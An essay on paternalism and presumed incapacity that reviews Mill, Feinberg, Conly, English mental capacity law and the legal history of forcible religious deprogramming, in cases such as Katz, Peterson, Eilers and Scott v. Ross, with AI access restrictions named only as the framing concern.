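# Presumed incapacity to choose: what the history of deprogramming shows about restricting AI use by adults deemed vulnerable

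## When may an adult be stopped from acting on their own judgment?

Paternalism is interfering with a person's choices for their own good. A law that makes motorcyclists wear helmets is paternalistic, and so is hiding sleeping pills from a depressed spouse. Liberal legal systems mostly leave adults free to make choices that hurt only themselves, with an exception for adults who cannot really choose, such as someone delirious with fever. The scope of that exception depends on who counts as unable to choose and who makes that judgment.

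Two practices, decades apart, rely on the exception. Deprogramming meant pressing a person to give up a belief or a group, usually while holding them against their will. From the 1970s, deprogrammers seized adult members of religious groups on the theory that the groups had brainwashed them, or removed their power to choose through systematic pressure. Today governments and AI companies limit what some people can get from AI assistants because they judge those users to be dependent, deluded or impaired, or because the users have not been shown to be adults. Blocking a chatbot's reply is far less serious than kidnapping someone, but both practices can involve presumed incapacity, which means treating a person as unable to choose because of a belief, group membership, trait or pattern of behaviour, without testing whether they can.

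### The man on the bridge

The standard example comes from the philosopher John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). An official sees a man about to step onto a bridge that inspectors have found unsafe, and there is no time to warn him. Mill argued that the official may seize the man and turn him back without really infringing his liberty, because liberty consists in doing what one desires, and the man "does not desire to fall into the river."

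Mill would let an official stop someone from crossing an unsafe bridge if the danger is an established fact and it is impossible to warn him. Where a fall is only a risk, Mill thought that nobody but the walker could judge whether his reason for crossing was good enough, so the official should warn him and then let him go. Mill took a similar view of poisons. The state may make sellers label them, since no buyer can wish not to know what is in the bottle. But it should not demand a doctor's certificate from every buyer, because that would make poisons expensive for all legitimate users and impossible for some to obtain.

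Mill makes an exception to the duty merely to warn for a child, a delirious person, or someone in a state of "excitement or absorption" that prevents the full use of reason. A doctor can check for delirium, but absorption is much vaguer. A new convert is absorbed, as are a novelist near the end of a book and a person who talks to a chatbot for six hours a day. Mill doesn't explain how the official could tell when absorption has gone too far.

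### How voluntary is voluntary enough?

The American philosopher Joel Feinberg developed that exception into a theory. In *Hard Cases for the Harm Principle*, he argued that a choice is fully voluntary when the person knows the relevant facts and acts free of coercion and compulsion. Misinformation, excitement, drink, neurotic compulsion and poor reasoning each make a choice less voluntary. Voluntariness comes in degrees, and most choices, harmful or harmless, fall in the middle. A man who sprinkles arsenic on his eggs, believing it is salt, is near the bottom of the scale. He has not chosen to poison himself, and a friend who knocks the plate away frustrates nothing he wants. Feinberg held that insofar as a choice is not voluntary, it is as "alien" to the person as somebody else's choice would be.

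Soft paternalism follows from this. A soft paternalist interferes only when a choice is not voluntary, or for as long as it takes to find out whether it is. A hard paternalist will also interfere with a voluntary choice because it is bad for the chooser. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Paternalism* illustrates the difference with a variant of Mill's example of a man about to cross an unsafe bridge. In this version, the man speaks only Japanese, and nobody present can explain the danger to him. The soft paternalist holds him back until someone can. If he turns out to know about the danger and wants to cross anyway, even in order to die, the soft paternalist lets him, but the hard paternalist may still stop him.

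Feinberg thought that a policeman who sees John Doe about to chop off his own hand with an ax may use force at once, because people in their right minds almost never do that. But this rests on a presumption about people in general, so Feinberg wanted Doe to be able to rebut it before an official tribunal, which would ask whether the choice was really his, not whether it was wise. The stronger the presumption against Doe, the more careful the procedure and the stricter the standards of evidence should be. Even a plainly impaired choice deserves respect if it is harmless; for example, a drunk may walk home along a safe road. In a footnote to *Legal Paternalism* (1971), Feinberg remarked that great philosophers have held beliefs that other perfectly rational people found unreasonable, so a single instance of unreasonableness is poor evidence that somebody is irrational in general.

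As Richard Arneson recounts in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, Feinberg later held that the graver and less reversible the harm, the more voluntary the choice has to be. This seems sensible, but it also gives anyone who wants to interfere a way to justify it, since almost any choice will look insufficiently voluntary if the harm sounds catastrophic enough.

Arneson, who defends hard paternalism, thinks Feinberg exaggerated in calling nonvoluntary choices the choices "of no one at all." Some people are impetuous by settled disposition, so a rash decision may be very much their own. Arneson also argues that later regret doesn't make interference soft paternalism. If young people knowingly take up smoking because it suits their self-image, stopping them is hard paternalism even if their older selves will regret smoking, because voluntariness concerns the quality of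 the choice when it is made. By the same logic, a hard-paternalist rescue doesn't become soft paternalism because the person is grateful afterwards.

### Conly's case against autonomy

Some philosophers would stop sorting choices by how voluntary they are. In *Against Autonomy*, Sarah Conly begins with a neighbour about to drink antifreeze that he thinks is a sports drink. She tells him what it is, but he refuses to believe her. She would pull his arm away, and so would most people. She thinks ordinary life is full of similar situations. People smoke, borrow too much and save too little because of errors in reasoning that psychologists have documented and that information does not correct. Conly would make cigarettes illegal. When she wrote, about a fifth of American adults still smoked, although most smokers probably wished they did not.

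Soft paternalists would say that the antifreeze drinker is misinformed and the smoker is not. Conly argues that there is no natural line between informed and uninformed choices, or between voluntary and involuntary ones. Her example is a motorcyclist who knows that riding without a helmet raises the risk of grave injury but cannot vividly picture life after one. He "sort of" knows the risk, which is how most of us know most things. In Conly's view, lawmakers should instead ask whether a given intervention does people more good than harm, counting their resentment as a harm.

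This argument is strong, and Feinberg's sliding scale is vulnerable to it. The argument is weakest when it concerns how people weigh one good against another. A smoker who values the pleasure above some extra years of life may have made no mistake. If so, a legislator who bans cigarettes is replacing the smoker's priorities rather than correcting an error.

Conly's argument also gives limited support for restricting a particular group. Everyone has the flaws in reasoning that she describes, and she says explicitly that they therefore do not justify "giving one group power over others." A ban on cigarettes also binds the legislators who vote for it, whereas presumed incapacity divides adults into those who can choose and those who cannot, and lets the first group decide for the second.

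### Capacity: one decision at one time

Judges and doctors have to decide whether people can make their own choices, even though philosophers have not settled when a choice stops being voluntary. In England and Wales they apply the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which is a useful standard because Parliament wrote it to prevent hasty judgments of incapacity. Anyone applying the Act must assume that a person has capacity unless it is shown otherwise. They must take all practicable steps to help the person decide before treating them as unable to, and they may not treat them as unable merely because the decision is unwise.

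Under section 2 of the Act, capacity means being able to make a particular decision when it has to be made, not general mental fitness. A person who cannot make the decision lacks capacity only if the cause is an impairment or disturbance in how their mind or brain works, which may be temporary. An assessor cannot establish a lack of capacity merely from the person's age or appearance, or from a condition or behaviour that might lead others to make unjustified assumptions.

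Section 3 breaks the ability to decide into four parts:

- understanding the information relevant to the decision, including the foreseeable consequences of deciding either way or of not deciding;
- retaining that information, if only for a short time;
- using or weighing it in reaching the decision;
- communicating the decision by any means.

A person who cannot do one of these, even with an explanation in simple language or pictures, is unable to make the decision.

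Suppose a surgeon wants to amputate a seventy-year-old man's badly infected foot. He refuses because he wants to be buried whole, as his father was. The surgeon explains that the infection will probably kill him within weeks. He repeats this back in his own words and still remembers it that afternoon. He tells her that he would like to live, but not if it means losing his foot, and that his answer is no. He has all four abilities, so his refusal stands even though the surgeon thinks his reason for dying is a terrible one.

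A man with an infected foot might have a high fever and insist that the foot is healthy and the black skin is boot polish. If the fever leaves him unable to understand or use the fact that his foot is infected, he lacks capacity to decide about its treatment, and the doctors must act in his best interests. He may still be able to make other decisions, such as who visits him. If the fever breaks, the doctors have to ask him about the foot again.

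Assessors' own opinions can most easily influence how they judge the third ability. A surgeon who finds the burial plan absurd may conclude that nobody who had weighed the facts could have chosen it. The requirement to show that an impairment caused the inability is meant to guard against this, but it works only if somebody checks. 39 Essex Chambers' *Mental Capacity Report* (2026), a bulletin by specialist barristers, covers *Nottinghamshire County Council v JW*, in which the judge examined in detail whether what was essentially a low IQ could count as an impairment and whether it caused the inability. The barristers call such a case "rare."

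### Pressure from someone else

Suppose instead that the man has no fever, but has a brother who stands to inherit his house. The brother sits by the bed all day, tells him that the surgeons are lying for money, and threatens to stop looking after him if he agrees to the operation. The man refuses surgery. His mind is sound, but he is under undue influence, which means that another person's pressure has overcome his will.

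English lawyers treat another person's influence separately from incapacity. *Using the Inherent Jurisdiction in Relation to Adults* (Ruck Keene, Butler-Cole and colleagues, 2022) tells social workers to look for the real reason a person seems unable to protect themselves. If the reason is an impairment, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 applies. If it is someone else's influence, the case may fall under the High Court's inherent jurisdiction, a protective power that judges developed outside statute. The two can overlap, since a person can lack capacity because an impairment stops them from understanding that a relative's interests may conflict with their own.

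Vulnerability is different from both incapacity and pressure from others. If the man had no brother and was eighty-five, deaf and alone, he would be easier than most people to harm or exploit, but that would not mean that he could not decide about his foot or that anyone was pressuring him. In *Re SA* (2005), an influential High Court case about a young woman at risk of an unsuitable marriage, Mr Justice Munby treated vulnerability only as evidence that made it easier to show that a case needed investigating.

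The leading decision on adults who have capacity but are under pressure is *DL v A Local Authority* (2012). DL, a man in his fifties, lived with his parents, aged 90 and 85. According to UK Human Rights Blog's report *Vulnerable adults still protected by High Court's "great safety net"* (2012), the judges proceeded on assumed facts, many of which DL disputed: that he was aggressive towards his parents, controlled their visitors, tried to make his father sign over the house, and pushed his mother to move into a care home against her wishes. They also assumed that both parents had capacity. The local authority had obtained an injunction restraining DL's behaviour. DL appealed, arguing that since the 2005 Act the courts had no power to interfere in the affairs of adults with capacity.

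The Court of Appeal ruled against DL, holding that the older power had survived the Act. The judges defended the power as a protection of autonomy, meant to help people like DL's parents regain their freedom to decide after someone else had taken it away. 39 Essex Chambers' case note *DL v A Local Authority & Others* (2012) records that Lord Justice McFarlane approved a "facilitative, rather than dictatorial" approach, with orders no wider than necessary and proportionate. Lord Justice Davis added that adults are entitled to be eccentric, obstinate and irrational, and that an unwise decision alone can never justify public intervention.

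The judgment leaves courts some discretion, because the judges declined to define a vulnerable adult and refused to limit the power to temporary orders that give a person space to think. 39 Essex Chambers concede that facilitating a person's decision and dictating it are not always easy to tell apart, but they illustrate the difference with diners who cannot read a Japanese menu in a restaurant where the staff speak no English. The diners cannot choose a dish, although nothing is wrong with their brains. A judge who wanted to help would find them an interpreter rather than order for them.

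In *DL* the injunction bound the son, not the parents. Ruck Keene and colleagues think injunctions should nearly always bind the person exerting the pressure, with orders against the pressured adult only in "truly exceptional" cases. They point out that a council seeking an order against the pressured adult would contradict itself, by telling the court that a woman is not acting of her own free will while asking it to punish her for disobeying an order not to see the man who influences her. They are stricter about confinement. Without evidence of a mental disorder that warrants it, they see no basis for even asking a court to deprive someone of their liberty, however well undue influence is proved.

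### The argument from presumed incapacity

People who override an adult's choice seldom say, with Conly, that autonomy is worth less than we suppose. They are more likely to say that they respect autonomy and that this person currently has none to respect. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. An impairment, or pressure that works like one, produced the person's choice.
2. The choice is therefore not the person's own.
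3. Overriding it therefore does not violate the person's autonomy.
4. The people who override it can tell that all this is true of the person in front of them.

Step 1 is a factual claim about what caused a choice, and step 4 is a factual claim about how reliably someone can detect that cause. Steps 2 and 3 are moral claims about what makes a choice a person's own and what we owe to people whose choices are not their own.

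Soft paternalists accept some version of the moral steps, so the argument can appeal to people who dislike paternalism. Arneson's impetuous man is a problem for step 2. Step 3 justifies less than it seems to, because a person whose choice is not autonomous still has an interest in not being locked up or frightened. In Feinberg's example, the drunk is still allowed to walk home. If a choice is not autonomous because of another person's pressure, *DL* suggests acting against whoever applies it. Mill considered a similar case, that of gambling-house keepers who profit from other people's weakness, and could not decide whether it was fair to punish the keeper and let the gambler go free.

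The facts are easy to establish in the bridge example, because inspectors have examined the planks and the walker can correct any mistake about his wishes once he has a chance to explain himself. Beliefs and attachments are harder to judge because the person's own explanation may be discounted. If a convert insists that she joined freely, a deprogrammer who believes in brainwashing can reply that a brainwashed person would say the same. Feinberg's tribunal would not help her, because on this reasoning anything she told it would count as further evidence against her.

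The reasoning can also be circular. The person overriding a choice infers impairment from the choice itself ("nobody in their right mind would join"), then dismisses the choice because of the impairment. The 2005 Act does not allow an assessor to do this. If her only evidence of incapacity is a decision she finds foolish, she must presume that the person can make it.

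## What was deprogramming, and how did the law treat it?

Deprogramming began with Ted Patrick, who had no training in medicine or psychology. He had left school in the tenth grade, run a nightclub in Tennessee and become an activist in San Diego's black community. By 1971 he was a community affairs assistant to Ronald Reagan, then governor of California. That year a mother asked him to help find her son, who had gone off with a religious group called the Children of God. Its members had approached Patrick's own son a week earlier. Patrick pretended to join the group to observe it. He came to believe that its recruiters used brain waves from their own eyes and fingertips to put young people into a trance, and that constant indoctrination then kept them in it.

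Patrick held that people in this state could not reason normally and would respond only to force. He or his helpers seized the convert, took them to a guarded place, denounced the group for hours while distressed relatives looked on, and threatened never to let the convert go. This could last for days or weeks. Some deprogrammers withheld food and sleep, and some burned pictures of the group's leader, hoping the shock would start the convert thinking again. Carol Giambalvo, who worked for an anti-cult organisation in the 1980s, recalled that street abductions were less common than locking people up in their own homes, a cabin or a motel room. She described beatings, handcuffs, weapons and rape, though only in a minority of cases, and she still thought deprogramming had helped to free many people.

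Sylvia Buford, an associate of Patrick, divided a successful deprogramming into five stages:

1. The deprogrammers discredit the group's leader.
2. They point out contradictions between what the group teaches and what it does, for example by asking how the leader can preach love while exploiting people.
3. The convert reaches a breaking point, starts to accept the deprogrammers' view and doubts the group.
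4. The convert voices complaints of their own about the group.
5. The convert identifies with the deprogrammers and thinks as an opponent of the group.

Nobody checks at any stage of Buford's scheme whether the convert is capable of choosing. A soft paternalist would let Mill's walker cross the unsafe bridge once he understood the danger. But under Buford's scheme, a convert who hears all the arguments and still wants to return to the group has not yet reached the third stage.

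Nobody knows how many people were deprogrammed. Patrick claimed over a thousand deprogrammings by 1976, and by 1980 he said families had hired him more than 2,000 times. In his 1976 book *Let Our Children Go!* he gave his average fee as $1,500, which he said mainly covered expenses. He testified in 1978 that he charged between $2,000 and $5,000, and in 1979 he told an interviewer that he charged $10,000. Many others took up the work, including some whom Patrick had trained. The Citizens' Freedom Foundation, later the Cult Awareness Network, was the main American organisation opposed to the new religious groups. It publicly distanced itself from deprogramming in the late 1970s but kept referring families to deprogrammers.

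### Targets beyond religion

Patrick came to regard thousands of groups as cults that shared the same techniques and aims. In 1980 the parents of Susan Wirth, a 35-year-old teacher in San Francisco, paid him $27,000 to deprogram her because they objected to her politics. She belonged to the Coalition to Fight the Death Penalty and the African People's Solidarity Committee. Four people pushed her into a van and gagged her. They kept her handcuffed to a bed for two weeks, denied her food and water, and threatened her repeatedly. Wirth went back to her causes and spoke out against deprogramming, but she did not press charges.

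In October 1981 two men sprayed Stephanie Riethmiller's girlfriend with mace and forced Riethmiller into a van outside her apartment in Cincinnati. Her father was in the van. Her parents had paid $8,000 to have her "deprogrammed" out of the relationship. She testified that a man and a woman Patrick had recommended held her in a cabin in Alabama for seven days, that the woman constantly lectured her on the evils of homosexuality, and that the man sexually assaulted her on five successive nights. The man was acquitted of sexual assault but later got 28 days for assault, and the woman got 38 days in jail. A jury acquitted Patrick. Her parents received immunity in return for testifying.

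Other clients wanted him to end a relative's marriage or reverse a relative's change of church. In 1979 he helped a mother try to make her daughter divorce her husband of seven months. In 1990 an Amish man hired him to bring back his wife, who had left for a more liberal sect. This deprogramming was meant to return her to the stricter community, even though isolation and total commitment supposedly made a group a cult.

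Patrick relied on relatives to tell him who needed help, and relatives tend to notice changes they dislike. A belief in brainwashing does not by itself imply that somebody's girlfriend or opposition to the death penalty is a symptom. But any lasting change in a person's loyalties could be described as programming, and the person's denial did not count against the diagnosis.

### Getting a judge to hand over an adult

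Parents who feared a kidnapping charge could apply for a conservatorship, a court order giving one person legal control over another adult's person or property. These orders mainly protected the property of people who could not manage it, but in the 1970s parents began using them to gain custody of grown children long enough to have them deprogrammed. *Deprogramming*, a paper from that decade by the sociologists Shupe, Spielmann and Stigall, described "a growing wave of sympathy among the courts and legislators" for detaining members of marginal religions and changing their beliefs against their will.

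Some judges required very little evidence or process. Christianity Today's *Deprogramming Cults Fight Back* reported on a federal lawsuit against a Maryland judge who had secretly declared a woman mentally incompetent, allegedly without psychiatric testimony or due process. The judge's order authorised "lay persons" to counsel, examine and treat her. *Baer v. Baer* (1978), in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, concerned Lawrence Baer, whose parents had obtained a conservatorship in Marin County. His complaint alleged that a foundation's agents then seized him, with help from local police, while he was walking with his parents in Sausalito.

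The fullest record of such a case is the California Court of Appeal's *Katz v. Superior Court* (1977). In March 1977 five sets of parents asked a San Francisco judge for temporary control of their children, who were all over 21 and belonged to the Unification Church, the movement led by the Korean preacher Sun Myung Moon. The parents submitted identical declarations, which described abrupt changes of personality and expressed concern that "my child is not now acting on free will." Their lawyers told the judge that the five were victims of "psychological kidnaping." They said they had come to him because brainwashing was not a crime, which meant that the alleged brainwashers could not be punished for it.

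The hearing lasted more than two weeks. The father of Barbara Underwood, a 25-year-old member, said she had once been curious and critical but was now childlike, artificially cheerful and absorbed in a single system of beliefs. He said she worked long hours raising money in return for a little food and somewhere to put her sleeping bag. He agreed that she looked healthy, and said that she had her own mind but that it was "controlled like someone under hypnosis."

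A psychiatrist and a psychologist jointly examined the five for the parents, in interviews of about an hour and a quarter. The parents' lawyer had asked the psychiatrist to report in writing on whether the five were under "coercive persuasion," the experts' term for brainwashing. He described all of them in much the same words, as wide-eyed, vague and badly informed about current events, with short attention spans and a "child-like inappropriate smile to all input." The psychologist had asked each of them to draw pictures, which she testified resembled drawings by prisoners of war. She considered the situation an emergency and thought the only suitable treatment was the "reality therapy" available at a ranch in Arizona. The ranch's director, who also testified for the parents, acknowledged that people undergoing deprogramming were told they could not leave.

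Both experts made damaging concessions. The psychiatrist agreed that Underwood was not psychotic, had not been hypnotised and showed no symptoms of any standard medical diagnosis. He saw no sign that her mental state would deteriorate rapidly over the next thirty days. The psychologist agreed that what she had found did not fit any category in the standard diagnostic manual.

All five members testified that nobody had coerced them. One, Leslie Brown, had left the group, thought about it for four days and gone back. But their testimony also showed that recruiters had used another organisation's name and did not mention Moon until newcomers had been with them for some time. A psychiatrist for the members said that coercive persuasion without drugs, hypnosis, captivity or some greater fear was only a speculative theory, and that the parents' experts were describing ordinary religious devotion.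 A psychologist gave the five members three tests and found nothing wrong.

The judge granted all five conservatorships without making any findings of fact. He called the family the essence of civilisation, and said that he could see "the love here of a parent for his child" and did not even have to go beyond that. The parents' love, though probably real, had no bearing on whether the five could make their own decisions.

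### How the appeal judges decided *Katz*

The members went to the appeal court the next day, 25 March. Three days later the judges limited the parents to feeding and housing their children, and barred them from using anyone to change the children's beliefs. The members' lawyers complained that the parents were disobeying the order. The parents denied it and said that two of the five had asked for deprogramming. By 11 April Underwood, Brown and Jacqueline Katz had dropped their lawyers and consented to the conservatorships, so the judges dismissed their petitions. Underwood's former lawyers said they could not find out whether she had acted freely.

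The three might have changed their minds for good reasons once they were away from the group, or given in to forbidden pressure. The judges never held a hearing on the question. They ended the contempt proceedings partly because a hearing might upset families that had "probably" settled down, and partly because it might reach only parents who had acted out of devotion. The remaining two, Jan Kaplan and John Hovard, whom the parents' psychiatrist had considered the most disturbed of the five, both won on three separate grounds.

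One ground was vagueness. The statute let a judge appoint a conservator for anyone "likely to be deceived or imposed upon by artful or designing persons," a phrase dating from 1891. The appeal judges thought the phrase might have a clear enough meaning where a person stood to lose property, because such a loss can be measured. They found it too vague for "the world of ideas," where there is no agreed truth to measure deception against and where advertisers and salesmen try to influence everybody. Because a conservatorship over a person takes away liberty, the judges required the precision of a criminal statute, which the phrase lacked.

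They also held that the orders would have been wrong even under a clear statute. Nobody had shown that Hovard or Kaplan was physically unhealthy or unable to find food, clothing and shelter. Under California's mental health law, a person who cannot provide for those basic needs is "gravely disabled," and the judges found no authority for taking away the liberty of any adult less disabled than that. If brainwashing had made somebody ill, the parents would have to use that law, with its procedural safeguards, because "to do less," the judges wrote, "is to license kidnaping for the purpose of thought control."

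The last ground was religious freedom. The parents had argued that religion was irrelevant because the only issue was whether their children had lost the ability to reason. The judges doubted that anybody could separate that issue from religion. A court that asks whether "faith" or "coercive persuasion" changed a person's way of life is already examining the faith, and in *United States v. Ballard* (1944) the US Supreme Court had forbidden juries to decide whether religious doctrines were true. The state therefore could not confine believers for treatment unless they were gravely disabled.

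The judges said that "reasonable minds could differ" about the theory of brainwashing, and they accepted that the parents' evidence, if believed, was enough to show that brainwashing had left the five open to deception. The parents lost because even proof of brainwashing would not have entitled them to custody. The judges thus rejected the conclusion of the argument from presumed incapacity without deciding whether its first step was true.

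Grave disability depends on whether people can feed, clothe and house themselves, so this threshold misses those who can do so but cannot understand or weigh a particular decision. A court applying the Mental Capacity Act 2005 would consider whether the person could make that decision. The Californian rule is cruder, but a judge can apply it without forming an opinion about Reverend Moon or his teachings.

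By the time of the judgment, California had rewritten its statute along the same lines. Supporters of deprogramming sought laws authorising it elsewhere, and lawmakers in Connecticut, Illinois, Kansas, Nebraska, New Jersey, New York, Ohio, Oregon and Texas proposed bills that would have legalised involuntary deprogramming or extended conservatorships to cover it. Only New York's legislature passed any, one in 1980 and another in 1981. Governor Hugh Carey vetoed both because they violated religious and other constitutional freedoms.

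### Sympathetic juries and the *Peterson* case

Deprogrammers who acted without a court order risked prosecution, but judges and juries often took their side. In 1974 a Seattle judge acquitted Patrick of kidnapping Kathe Crampton, a member of the Love Family, and compared him to someone who runs into the street to save a child from traffic. The comparison resembles Mill's example of the bridge, but Crampton was an adult, and she had escaped from Patrick and returned to the group. A Denver jury later acquitted two other deprogrammers of kidnapping a member of the Unification Church.

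No single rule easily explains the verdicts in Patrick's own cases. In 1975 a California court convicted him of holding a 19-year-old Hare Krishna convert against her will and sentenced him to one year. In August 1980 a California jury acquitted him over the alleged kidnapping of a 24-year-old Scientologist. The same month he was convicted of conspiracy, kidnapping and false imprisonment over the abduction of Roberta McElfish, a 26-year-old waitress from Tucson who had escaped before the deprogramming began. He was sentenced to another year in prison, and in 1985 to three more for violating probation.

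The idea that converts had lost the power to choose was most successful in Minnesota. OpenCasebook's *False Imprisonment* reprints the state supreme court's decision in *Peterson v. Sorlien* (1980). Susan Jungclaus Peterson was 21 and had joined a group called The Way at college, after which her grades fell. She sold the car her father had given her and worked as a waitress to pay her contributions. In May 1976 her father picked her up at the end of term and, instead of taking her home, drove her to a house in Minneapolis where a deprogrammer was waiting.

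He admitted that she did not go to the basement bedroom willingly. She curled up on the bed, put her fingers in her ears and cried, and she pleaded with several people to let her go. She lunged at her father, and he held her in his arms for perhaps half an hour. She also testified that the deprogrammer had threatened to have her committed to a state hospital. By the third day she had become friendly. She went roller-skating, played softball near two policemen, and flew to Ohio, where an FBI agent asked whether she was safe. On the sixteenth day her parents asked her to sign a paper releasing them from liability. She refused, walked outside with a puppy she had bought in Ohio, and waved down a police car. She returned to The Way and her fiancé, and then sued.

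The jury found no false imprisonment, but it found two of the women involved, one of them the deprogrammer, liable for intentionally inflicting emotional distress and ordered them to pay a total of $10,000 in punitive damages. The state supreme court upheld both parts of the verdict. For the last thirteen days, the judges had an ordinary reason to reject the false imprisonment claim, because Peterson had plenty of chances to leave and did not take them. The first three days were much harder to justify. For those, the judges reasoned that The Way's indoctrination might have impaired her ability to consent, that she regained it only after three days of deprogramming, and that her later cooperation counted as consent to the whole period.

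The judges turned this into a general rule. Under that rule, restricting an adult child's movements is not false imprisonment if the parents or their agents are convinced that the child's judgment is impaired, reasonably believe that the child is in a cult, and obtain the child's assent "at some juncture." The judges added that they did not endorse self-help, and that they would have given consent less weight between people who were not parent and child.

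Peterson first screamed to be let out, then cooperated and played softball, and finally returned to The Way and went to court. The judges treated only her cooperation as decisive evidence of her wishes. That required assuming that she had been impaired at the start, which was the point in dispute. If deprogramming had restored her judgment, her decision to go back deserved at least as much weight as her cooperation.

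Two judges dissented on this point. Justice Rosalie Wahl noted that good intentions are no defence to false imprisonment and that a Michigan court had refused to let later consent excuse an earlier seizure. She agreed that parents may argue with their adult children as much as they like, but said they may not restrain them to do it. Justice James Otis objected that the majority's only criterion for impaired judgment was that someone had embraced an unorthodox doctrine zealously enough to alarm a relative. He added that a captive may "assent" from exhaustion, or only until they recover.

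### Captives who pretended to agree

Four years later, a case in the same state bore out Otis's worry. *Eilers v. Coy* (1984), decided by the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, concerned William Eilers, a 24-year-old member of a small, authoritarian Christian group. In August 1982 he was leaving a clinic in Winona on crutches, with his pregnant wife, when men hired by the couple's families forced him into a van. They took him to a building with boarded-up windows and kept him handcuffed to a bed for at least two days. After resisting for several days, he pretended to consent. On the sixth day, as they were driving him to Iowa for more deprogramming, he jumped out of the car and shouted for help.

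The deprogrammers cited *Peterson* and said that Eilers had consented by the fourth day. Judge Harry MacLaughlin replied that many people in such a position would feign consent out of fear or to escape. Unlike Peterson, Eilers had never been free to leave, and his captors had planned to keep him for a week whether he consented or not. The judge ruled that this was false imprisonment and left only the damages to the jury.

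Judge MacLaughlin also rejected the defence of necessity. Eilers's relatives thought he was suicidal, because he had written to his grandmother that demons were telling him to kill himself. Three weeks before the abduction, a psychiatric social worker had interviewed him and told the family there were no legal grounds to confine him. MacLaughlin nevertheless assumed, for the sake of argument, that the danger was real. Even then, he said, necessity would justify holding Eilers only until the captors could reach the proper authorities, and only by the least restrictive means. The captors could have gone to the police, started commitment proceedings or found a psychiatrist. They did none of this in the five and a half days they held him, and the judge noted that the first five were business days.

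The ruling fits Feinberg's view that the man with the ax may be seized at once but is owed a hearing afterwards. MacLaughlin condemned the decision to keep Eilers away from anyone who could have ruled on his condition. He wrote that his ruling would not be popular. Eilers's wife, whom the deprogrammers had taken at the same time, stayed with them, never returned to the group and later divorced him.

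Victims could also sue under a civil-rights statute of 1871. In the Fourth Circuit's *Ward v. Connor* (1981), Thomas Ward, a 28-year-old member of the Unification Church, alleged that his parents and others had kidnapped him on his way to an airport in Virginia, held him captive and abused him. A lower court had dismissed his claim of a conspiracy against his civil rights because, it said, his parents had acted out of concern for him and not out of prejudice. The appeal judges did not dispute the parents' concern, but they allowed the claim to proceed because Ward had also accused the defendants of hostility towards his church and of conspiring to stop him from travelling between states. They did not decide whether his account was true. Parental concern therefore did not automatically defeat such a claim, although in *Eilers* MacLaughlin left it to the jury to decide whether the captors had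 acted from prejudice or concern.

### Suing the group instead

If a religious group takes away people's ability to choose, a court can act against the group and leave its members alone. The Supreme Court of California let former members pursue such a case in *Molko v. Holy Spirit Assn* (1988). David Molko was 27 and had just passed the Pennsylvania bar examination when two men began talking to him at a San Francisco bus stop in January 1979. He asked whether they had a religious connection, and they said no. They invited him to dinner, and that night he rode in a van to a farm several hours away.

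The days there consisted of exercise, lectures, discussion and singing, and a group member went with Molko even to the bathroom. He twice said that he wanted to go back to the city, and each time his hosts persuaded him to stay. On the twelfth day somebody told him that he was with the Unification Church. He was angry and confused, but he stayed, later gave the church $6,000 and became a member. Tracy Leal, a 19-year-old student, asked her recruiters whether they were "Moonies", and they said they were not. She learned the truth after twenty-two days. Deprogrammers hired by the parents abducted both of them, taking Molko as he left the last session of the California bar examination. Both gave up the church and then sued it for fraud.

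The church conceded for the sake of argument that its members had lied, but argued that Molko and Leal had known the truth before they formally joined. Molko and Leal replied that by then the church had brainwashed them and they could no longer decide to leave. The judges declined to say whether brainwashing exists, but held that a jury should hear the evidence because respectable experts disagreed. The Los Angeles Times' *Church Can Be Sued on Recruiting* reported the vote as 6 to 1.

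The church relied on *Katz*, but the judges found the two cases very different. The parents in *Katz* had wanted to remove believers from their community and eradicate their beliefs. Molko and Leal were former members complaining about how the church had treated them, and a verdict for them would leave every current member free to believe, to worship, and to recruit without deception. The judges contrasted a novice who knowingly enters a monastery with a person who submits to intense influence without knowing it.

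English judges later took a similar approach in *DL*, with an injunction against the son rather than his parents. But this approach still raises the question of incapacity. Molko studied for and sat a bar examination during the period when, by his own account, he was incapable of deciding whether to remain in the church. Both could be true, since capacity can differ from one decision to the next, but a jury would have had to determine whether he had lost the capacity to make this one. Carl Anderson thought no jury should decide that question. In his partial dissent, published under the title *Leal v. Holy Spirit Ass'n for Unification of World Christianity*, he described the alleged manipulation as religious persuasion and argued that the First Amendment protected it. He agreed with his colleagues in rejecting the false imprisonment claim.

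The church sued Neil Maxwell, whom it accused of kidnapping and deprogramming Molko. The trial court dismissed the case, but a court of appeal revived it, and the California Supreme Court agreed that it should go ahead.

### The end of forcible deprogramming in the United States

Margaret Singer, a psychologist who had examined Molko and Leal, was also due to testify as an expert in *United States v. Fishman* (1990). Steven Fishman, charged with mail fraud, wanted to plead insanity, arguing that the Church of Scientology had brainwashed him. The federal judge would not let Singer or the sociologist Richard Ofshe present that theory to the jury. He found that scientists had studied how captors coerce prisoners, but that the claim that religious groups could do the same without physical force lacked enough support among psychologists and sociologists. The decision covered only what the jury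 could hear in one criminal trial and bound no other court, but it was a serious setback for a theory that depended on expert witnesses.

*Scott v. Ross* did more than any other case to stop forcible deprogramming. In 1991 the mother of Jason Scott, an 18-year-old member of a Pentecostal church in Washington state, hired the deprogrammer Rick Ross after a volunteer for the Cult Awareness Network recommended him. Ross and his helpers held Scott for five days in a house by the sea. Like Eilers, Scott pretended to give in, and escaped when they took him to a restaurant.

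A criminal jury acquitted Ross, but in 1995 a civil jury awarded Scott $875,000 in compensation. It added punitive damages of $2.5 million against Ross and about $1 million against the Cult Awareness Network, which it held responsible as a co-conspirator. The network went bankrupt, and in 1998 the federal appeal court for the western states upheld the verdict against it. Scott had by then settled with Ross for $5,000 and 200 hours of his professional services. The verdict made the referring organisation pay, which threatened the system through which frightened parents found deprogrammers. Few people in the United States attempted forcible deprogramming afterwards. Many practitioners had already turned to exit counselling, in which they try to persuade people through talks those people are free to end.

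### Spain and Japan

In Spain the authorities took part in deprogramming. In 1984 police in Catalonia raided a group called the Centro Esotérico de Investigaciones. A judge released the members but suggested handing them over to their families and encouraging them to enter psychiatric care voluntarily. The police took six of them to a hotel outside Barcelona, where their relatives and an anti-cult association kept them under guard for about ten days of deprogramming. A Spanish court later acquitted those involved, partly because it considered their motives good.

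The European Court of Human Rights disagreed in *Riera Blume and Others v. Spain* (1999), holding that Spain had violated the six members' right to liberty. The families and the association had guarded the members, but they could not have done so without the active help of the Catalan police. Because the judges had found the detention unlawful, they saw no need to rule separately on freedom of religion. Like the Californian judges in *Katz*, they did not have to decide whether the group had brainwashed anyone.

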